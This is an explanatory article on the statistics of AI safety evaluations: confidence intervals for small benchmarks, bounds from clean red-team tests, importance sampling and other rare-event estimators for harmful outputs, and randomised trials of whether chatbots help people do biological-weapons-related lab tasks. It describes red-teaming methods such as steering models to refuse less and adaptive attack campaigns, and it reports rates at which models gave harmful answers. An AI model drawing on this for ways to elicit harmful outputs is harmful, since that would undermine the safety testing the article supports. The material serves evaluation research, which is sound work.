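Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the coverage of each kind of interval, which is how often it contains the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each accuracy, simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower for smaller tests. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three.

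The bootstrap also had low coverage, because resampling a test with no failures can never produce one. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size. The usual formula also failed on real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question maths competition, where it gave some models intervals of zero width and others intervals that extended past 0% or 100%.

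Bowyer and colleagues found similar problems in comparisons between two models and in tests with clustered questions, where clustered standard errors did not restore coverage. Only Bayesian methods designed for each case did well throughout. Those methods had an advantage because the simulated accuracies came from the uniform distribution that the methods assume. With other distributions, their coverage was still generally no worse than the usual formula's.

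"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" recommends the Wilson or Beta-posterior interval for a single model's pass rate, and Bayesian intervals for small comparisons. It sets no exact cut-off for when to avoid the usual formula, because the right number depends on the context. A large benchmark can also contain small tests. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

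Miller defends the simple formula for large tests. It is valid for any score with finite variance if there are many independent questions, so he considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. The formula also handles partial credit, which the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals do not. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the simple formula gives an interval of 57.0% to 63.0% and the Wilson method gives 56.9% to 63.0%.

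The usual confidence interval can be unreliable even in a large test if failures are rare. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the interval has zero width. Evaluators should therefore check the number of failures as well as the number of prompts.

### The rule of three

If a model fails at rate p, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

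(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. (The Clopper-Pearson limit is about 3.7/n, because it allows only 2.5% at each end.)

A 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million runs with no failures.

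Clustering weakens the bound. Suppose the 300 prompts consist of ten variants of each of 30 templates. If the variants of a template always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%. If the correlation within templates is 0.1, the effective sample size is 158 and the bound is about 1.9%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions that putting an effective sample size into such a formula is only a rough method. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. In this example, that model gives a bound of about 1.4%. Because the results of a clean test don't vary, the evaluator has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as a test of a weaker model on the same templates.

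### How much a clean test should change a belief

An upper bound shows which rates are compatible with the result. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result favours one rate over another. If the candidate rates are p₁ (higher) and p₀ (lower), the likelihood ratio of a clean test is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds in favour of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The test would find no failures 59% of the time at 0.1% and 77% of the time at 0.05%, so Λ is 0.77. After such a result, someone who had thought both rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%.

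If the candidate failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no failures would occur 0.5% of the time at the higher rate and 7.4% of the time at the lower. Λ is then 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. The same 520 results without a failure are strong evidence in this case because the higher rate would very likely have produced at least one.

| Higher candidate rate | Chance of a clean test with 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Prompts needed for Λ = 0.1 against half the rate |
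|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The small test is still inadequate with a different lower rate. Even if the alternative to 0.1% is a model that never fails, Λ is 0.59. Comparing two models is harder than assessing one. An evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model to detect a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power.

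The paper also argues that at common failure rates a clean test is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, however, one failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because the expected numbers of failures are 5.2 and 2.6. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean test favours the lower by a factor of only 1.3. Whatever the rates, one reproducible failure proves that the model can fail, a possibility that no number of clean runs can rule out.

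### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume independent trials. Expert attackers break this assumption when they adapt each prompt to the model's last reply. A hundred prompts adapted this way count as one trial, and a second trial requires starting again without any information from the first.

One failed attack campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is safe if the campaign would usually succeed against a dangerous model and fail against a safe one. If those success rates were 90% and 10%, for example, a failed campaign would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. Evaluators would need about 4,400 prompts without the behaviour to get equally strong evidence that its rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would be much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.67. Evaluators can estimate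 the success rate against dangerous models by attacking a model they know to be dangerous, but developers rarely report this check.

The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because it defines what counts as a failure. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers measures a higher rate, so finding no failures with that judge is evidence about a different event. If a judge catches only half of the failures, 300 responses with none flagged put the upper bound on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. False alarms become the larger problem when failures are very rare. If the true failure rate is 0.01%, a judge that wrongly flags one response in 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms for each real failure, so humans need to check the flagged responses.

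The third assumption, that test prompts resemble real use, is the hardest to meet. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so this difference doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad tests of misuse. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

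A mismatch between the test prompts and real use can make a bound on the failure rate too high or too low. If one use in 1,000 resembles the test prompts and the others are harmless, a failure rate of 1% on the test prompts means about ten failures in a million uses, not 10,000. But if attackers find prompts unlike any in the test, the true failure rate could be far above the bound.

### Importance sampling

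Very low failure rates occur in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 313 harmful queries. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries when it always chose the most likely token. When it answered each query 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

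Importance sampling estimates such rates with fewer samples. The evaluator draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each response a weight to correct for the alteration. If P(x) is the probability of response x under the original model, Q(x) its probability under the altered one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from K responses is

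(1/K) Σ_k h(x_k) × P(x_k) / Q(x_k).

The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever its response starts with the word "Sure", and never otherwise, and that this happens with probability 0.0001. An altered model starts with "Sure" half the time and is otherwise identical. About half of its responses are harmful. Giving each of these a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and the rest a value of zero, produces an average of about 0.0001, which is the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the standard error is about 4.5% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million samples for the same precision, and 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time.

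Suppose the original model has a second kind of harmful answer, also with a probability of 0.0001, which the altered model gives only once in 100,000 responses. The 500 samples will almost certainly contain no answers of this kind. The estimate will be about half the true rate, and its standard error will be too small to indicate the error.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is early work on this problem, using models of one to four layers. Wu and Hilton kept the temperature at 0 and varied the prompts to estimate how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

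"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability of a rare output from the model's activations without finding a prompt that causes it. The main version of activation extrapolation splits each activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. The prompts were strings of independently chosen tokens and the outputs were single tokens, so the test was far from realistic use.

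Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know, because their measure of error didn't work with estimates of zero. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially in the rarest cases. A new method that searches the model's internal states in stages was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The new method generally outperformed the others when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors tended to be overestimates.

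### Estimating the risk of full responses

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete responses. They made the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the comparison with ordinary sampling is a weak check at such low rates. It used 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which would contain about one failure at that rate, and it left out queries where those samples contained no failures.

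The estimates also depended heavily on how a query was worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one.

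Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't require an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model several times while it writes many responses in parallel. At each pause, they group the partial responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy responses in small groups that seem likely to become harmful and drop some from crowded groups. Copies split the original's weight, so a partial response with weight 1/1,000 might become ten with weight 1/10,000 each. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses at the end. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisy but doesn't bias it.

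Liu and colleagues tested several methods on toxic stories from a small model, with 14,336 samples per run and 40 runs. They also tried twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to guide the model towards the rare event. For one prompt, the results per 100,000 stories were as follows (the figures for ordinary sampling are calculated from the reference rate):

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Runs that returned zero |
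|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Importance sampling with a steered model | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, one of the best groupings | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

The weighted ensemble was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but the error in a single run was still typically larger than the rate being estimated. The other two methods rarely gave an estimate of zero, but their estimates varied more than those from ordinary sampling would. Small differences between the average estimates mean little. The reference rate is also uncertain by roughly 28%, because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

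Changing the definition of a failure after the test caused larger errors. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples for another prompt, the two methods that target a particular event underestimated the new rate by about 60%. These methods had rarely sampled the stories that counted as failures only under the lower threshold, much as the altered model had missed a second kind of harmful answer. The best weighted ensemble versions were within about 2% of the new rate, because all their text came from the original model.

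In a test of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated a rate of zero in all five runs for a request about illegal goods, although the reference rate was 0.25%. Importance sampling estimated 0.57% and the weighted ensemble 0.31%.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate for a given prompt, but users will send many prompts that the evaluator never tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of those prompts will be. They start with a sample of prompts and estimate each one's failure probability p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests a simple pattern for the highest values. If ψ = −ln(−ln p), and S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then in the upper tail

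ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor, where p is the failure probability of the worst prompt. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which means failure probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

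Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence about a dangerous substance, because calculating it takes little compute. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

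The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information as a failure, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The failure probabilities in that test were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors on this scale.

Since the line depends on only ten prompts, an unusual sample can change the forecast a lot. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the tested ones, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled, while a widely used model may receive billions of prompts.

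Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to estimate the failure probabilities and then predicting the worst case among unseen queries. Their predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They split 7,725 reworded queries at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so most of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of questions already in the forecast set.

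Outside evaluators often can't use these methods, because importance sampling with a steered model requires the model's weights and the best versions of the weighted ensemble require its internal activations. The experiments on full responses used single replies from models that don't reason before answering. An agent's failure may depend on hundreds of steps and on what its tools return, and nobody has shown that these methods give accurate estimates in that setting.

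## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks

A model can answer many questions about a dangerous task correctly and still be of little use to a person attempting it. Researchers measure uplift, the improvement in performance that a model provides, by running trials in which some participants have an AI model and others have only the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. Most published trials concern biological weapons, and many have had too few participants to detect anything but a very large effect.

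### Why human trials have low power

Researchers can run an AI agent hundreds of times, but each participant in a trial counts as only one observation. If a person attempts five tasks, the five results form a cluster, because a talented or hard-working person tends to do well on all of them.

People also differ widely. In a 2024 study, the research organisation RAND asked 15 small teams to plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the study for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that RAND later added a team that was very experienced with language models. That team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

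When researchers compare two models, pairing by question removes much of the shared noise. A trial usually can't compare a person with themselves on the same task, because somebody who has done a task once is no longer new to it. Differences in ability therefore stay in the comparison. If ability has a variance of τ² across people, and luck and everything else add σ², then with n people per arm the standard error of the difference is

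√(2(τ² + σ²) / n).

By the usual power formula, a trial with 25 people per arm has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with the same power requires about 390 people per arm.

Participants in the control group may also break the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that they may use commercial AI tools after hours. If 20% of them do so and benefit as much as the AI group, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the trial needs about 1.6 times as many people (1 / 0.8²).

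### Designs that get more from each participant

Stratified randomisation divides participants into groups, for example by experience, and splits each group evenly between the arms. Suppose half of 50 participants are skilled and score 3 points more than the rest on a ten-point scale. If researchers randomly assign 25 people to each arm, the share of skilled people typically differs between the arms by 14 percentage points, which moves the difference in scores by 0.4 points. Splitting each group evenly removes this error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends taking baseline skill and experience with AI into account, because some people benefit much more from a chatbot than others.

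Matching participants in pairs can reduce variance further. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial of penetration testing, breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people into pairs, mainly by their penetration testing experience, then randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. The analysis can then use the 20 differences within pairs. Matching helps only to the extent that experience predicts performance.

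Researchers can also adjust the results for a baseline covariate, such as participants' scores on a skills test taken before the trial. If the baseline and final scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment removes a fraction r² of the variance. A correlation of 0.6 removes 36%, which improves precision as much as adding about 56% more participants. The gain is usually smaller when the outcome is pass/fail and few participants pass.

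In a crossover trial, each person does one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it. Half of the participants use AI first, and the researchers also vary which task is done with AI. Taking the difference between each person's two scores cancels out their ability. Let τ² be the variance in ability between people and σ² the remaining variance in scores. If N people do one task in each condition, the variance of the estimated effect is 2σ² / N. If N people are split equally between two arms and do one task each, it is 4(τ² + σ²) / N. When ability accounts for half of the variance in scores, the crossover trial needs a quarter as many people, though each does two tasks instead of one.

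Crossover trials don't suit every question. A participant who learns a technique from the AI in the first half can still use it in the second half without the AI, which makes the AI appear less helpful than it was. Crossover trials also require two tasks that are similar in difficulty but different enough that doing one doesn't teach the other, and such pairs are hard to find for eight-week projects.

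A graded outcome can also help. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study on a harmless task, participants had eight hours to make a program run faster with one of two randomly assigned AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Every participant's progress contributes to such an estimate, whereas a goal that only one person in 20 reaches provides little information about the other 19.

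*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot and argues that statistical power is the wrong aim for these studies. It recommends measuring success at several points and recording how participants use the AI. These records can explain why a model helped or failed to help. But with a handful of people in each arm, researchers can't use them to separate the model's effect from differences between participants.

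### OpenAI's 2024 study

In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported what was then the largest trial of this kind. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

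Each participant did five written research tasks, each covering a different stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI scored accuracy, completeness and innovation on ten-point scales, and recorded the time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI found no clear effect on the other three outcomes. Experts may have gained more because of their expertise or because only they had an unrestricted model.

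OpenAI used one-sided t-tests, which test only for an improvement, and applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of comparisons. None of the differences was significant. OpenAI didn't publish the corrected threshold, but five outcomes, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all of them, the threshold was p < 0.001. At that threshold, a comparison of 25 people with 25 others has 80% power only for effects of at least 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 without the correction.

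OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive. The tests support the second conclusion, but a nonsignificant result doesn't establish the upper limit that "at most" implies. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points were only just significant in a single one-sided test, its 95% confidence interval would extend to about 1.9 points. Elsewhere OpenAI was more careful, writing that the unrestricted model may help experts find information, that the study could detect only very large effects, and that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives in this kind of test.

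OpenAI also wanted no more participants than the study needed, because each repetition would expose more people to information about creating biological threats.

### The dispute over the correction

Shortly afterwards Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. He accepts the Bonferroni correction when researchers search through many unrelated comparisons without a prior hypothesis. But he argued that a single test could answer this study's one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. A footnote in OpenAI's own report supports him, since it states that the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy, without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

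The argument for correcting is that OpenAI examined many results. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 uncorrected tests would produce two or three false positives on average, and a reader could pick out whichever looked most alarming. But the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, because the same people did all five tasks and their results were correlated. Using it also leaves open the objection that one overall test would have been enough.

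Marcus is right that total accuracy was the most natural test of the main question. The result would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had publicly named total accuracy as the main outcome before collecting the data, because people who choose an analysis afterwards can usually find one that suits them.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the task results were not independent. If the GPT-4 arm happened to include better biologists, it would tend to do better on all five tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between the five differences, all five would favour GPT-4 by chance about one time in six.

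Marcus also highlights a task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of 25 without it. A rise from 4% to 16% would be alarming if it were real. But if the five successes had fallen at random between the two arms, four or more would have landed in the GPT-4 arm 17% of the time, and this was one of ten such comparisons. The number of people needed to detect a rise of that size with 80% power is

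n = 2.8² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.12² ≈ 94 per arm.

With 25 participants per arm, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would detect a fourfold increase in the success rate only about 11% of the time. OpenAI used Barnard's test, which is somewhat more sensitive but still far from adequate. The study therefore could neither show nor rule out that GPT-4 quadruples the success rate on this task.

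### The Active Site trial

Two years later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger trial in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual biological safety filters. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that involve skills needed to build a virus. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

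The design avoided several of the earlier problems. Active Site preregistered completion of all three core tasks as the one main outcome, and assessors didn't know which arm the results came from. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. Only four people in the internet arm later reported using AI for help, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. However, Active Site stratified participants only by morning or afternoon session, for practical reasons, and the main test didn't adjust for differences in ability.

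Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was 0.76.

The trial's planners had expected far more people to succeed:

| | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
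|---|---|---|---|---|
| First core task | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Under these assumptions, 75 people per arm would have given 90% power. The internet arm performed roughly as expected on the first task, but the other two tasks were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested. Because the main outcome required success on all three, the trial had only nine successes in total.

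Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the success rate they observed in the internet arm. They measured effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in the two arms. The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to 17%. These calculations take only the base rate from the data, whereas observed power also uses the observed effect. Even with the trial's one-sided test, 80% power for an odds ratio of 2 would have required about 320 people per arm.

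### What the result rules out

The title of Rodriguez and others' later discussion of the trial asks why AI didn't help novices in the lab, as if the trial had established that it didn't. But the confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. There were so few successes that if one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

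The trial was designed to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2.15. The confidence interval for the risk ratio includes 2.15, so the trial didn't rule out the relative improvement its planners expected. But the interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the nine successes, runs from about −10 to +7 points, which rules out the expected absolute gain.

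These statements are consistent because doubling a small rate adds few percentage points. Which one matters depends on the question. If 1,000 novices like these made the same attempt, the upper limit of 7 points would mean about 70 extra successes. That is far fewer than the 216 the planning assumptions implied, but it might still be enough to change a safety decision.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result more precisely than many headlines do. It reports no significant advantage, says that one or two lucky participants could change the result, and concludes with "some confidence" that AI didn't have a large effect. That conclusion is fair if "large" means something like a threefold increase.

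### Getting more from the same data

The main outcome reduces eight weeks of work to a single yes or no, so Hong and colleagues also examined each task separately and how far each participant got. People with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest on the first core task, cell culture, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The one-sided p-value was 0.059, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.1.

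Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap on that task was wider, 79.7% to 62.5%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. Attendance came after the random assignment, so the regular attenders in the two arms may not have been comparable. Hong and colleagues made no correction for testing four separate tasks, because each measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would have met it. OpenAI and Active Site thus took opposite sides of the argument that Marcus started.

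Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each participant a skill level and each task a difficulty level, and pulls the estimated effects of AI on the tasks towards each other. For the core sequence, the estimated risk ratio was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

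On a ratio scale, the model's interval for the core sequence is about half as wide as the original interval. Narrowing the original that much by recruitment alone would take nearly four times as many participants. The gain comes partly from using results that the main outcome doesn't include and partly from assuming that AI has similar effects on different tasks.

A second analysis divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded the last step each person completed. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A separate model for each task gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. The 21 steps are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments, since everybody who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. If AI only led more people to start a task, that could still raise the number who completed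 every later step.

The registered outcome deserves more weight than these models as a test of whether AI helps novices complete the whole sequence. The researchers registered it before the trial began, and it requires few assumptions beyond random assignment. They lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had AI. By contrast, they built the pooled model after they knew that few people had finished, and chose it from several candidates. The pooled model also measures something somewhat different, because a large effect on easy tasks can raise the average even if AI doesn't help with the hardest one. The task-by-task results are harder to interpret because participants chose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks were open only to people who had completed an earlier one.

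The other analyses still add information beyond the registered outcome. Alternative versions of the pooled model gave similar overall estimates, and consistent with these, people with AI completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. These results can reasonably be read as a modest benefit on individual tasks, which a larger trial could test as its main outcome.

### What forecasters expected

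Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
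| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the models were less useful than expected. The trial contradicts the overall forecast of a 15-point gain, but its confidence interval for the risk ratio includes both the 2.25 implied by all participants' forecasts and the 2 implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. Forecasters most clearly misjudged how difficult the tasks were, and the virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated novices the most.

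The results changed forecasters' opinions only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is sensible because the null result had such a wide interval.

The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Such gains would be very hard to detect. If 5% succeed without AI and 7% with it, a trial needs about 2,200 people per arm for 80% power, compared with only about 70 per arm if 20% succeed with AI.

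### Other trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Several are very small:

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts in three arms | No significant difference |
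| Anthropic, 2025, in a laboratory | 8 people | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Odds ratio of 4.16 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Risk ratio of 0.79 |

If Anthropic's laboratory trial put four people in each arm, it had 80% power only for effects of at least two standard deviations, so its null result is almost uninformative. In another Anthropic trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The comparison lists these ratios without a significance test.

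*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest positive result. Novices were given questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They worked either with access to several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, or with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. The summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

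This study had fewer participants than Active Site's but many more results. Ten people without a scientific background answered about 200 written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI, so differences in their ability largely cancelled out. The written results are therefore precise for these ten people, but ten is a small sample of novices. The other 47 participants each typically did one programming task, either with or without AI.

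The longest task had about 15 participants and showed no uplift. The average score was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI helped less because participants received the key scientific paper at the start. With so few people, chance is also a plausible explanation.

Both trials used models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain why only one found a large effect. Physical work may be harder to learn from a chatbot. Hong and colleagues found that participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Active Site's interval for the core tasks, expressed as an odds ratio, runs from about 0.2 to 3.0 and slightly overlaps the interval from the computer-based tasks.

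Participants don't always use a model to its full ability. On most of the benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison, the best AI model working alone outscored the novices who had AI. The opposite happened in the penetration testing study, where the AI agent working alone failed to get into any of the internal machines. *Beyond Automation* interprets this as evidence that deeper attacks still needed a human in that setting. Trials with people and tests of the model alone measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

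### How quickly the results age

Developers release new models much faster than researchers can run trials. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the Active Site trial, says four new frontier models came out during it. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the last weeks, so the AI treatment changed partway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping one version fixed, which would make the treatment clearer, but the result would become outdated just as quickly.

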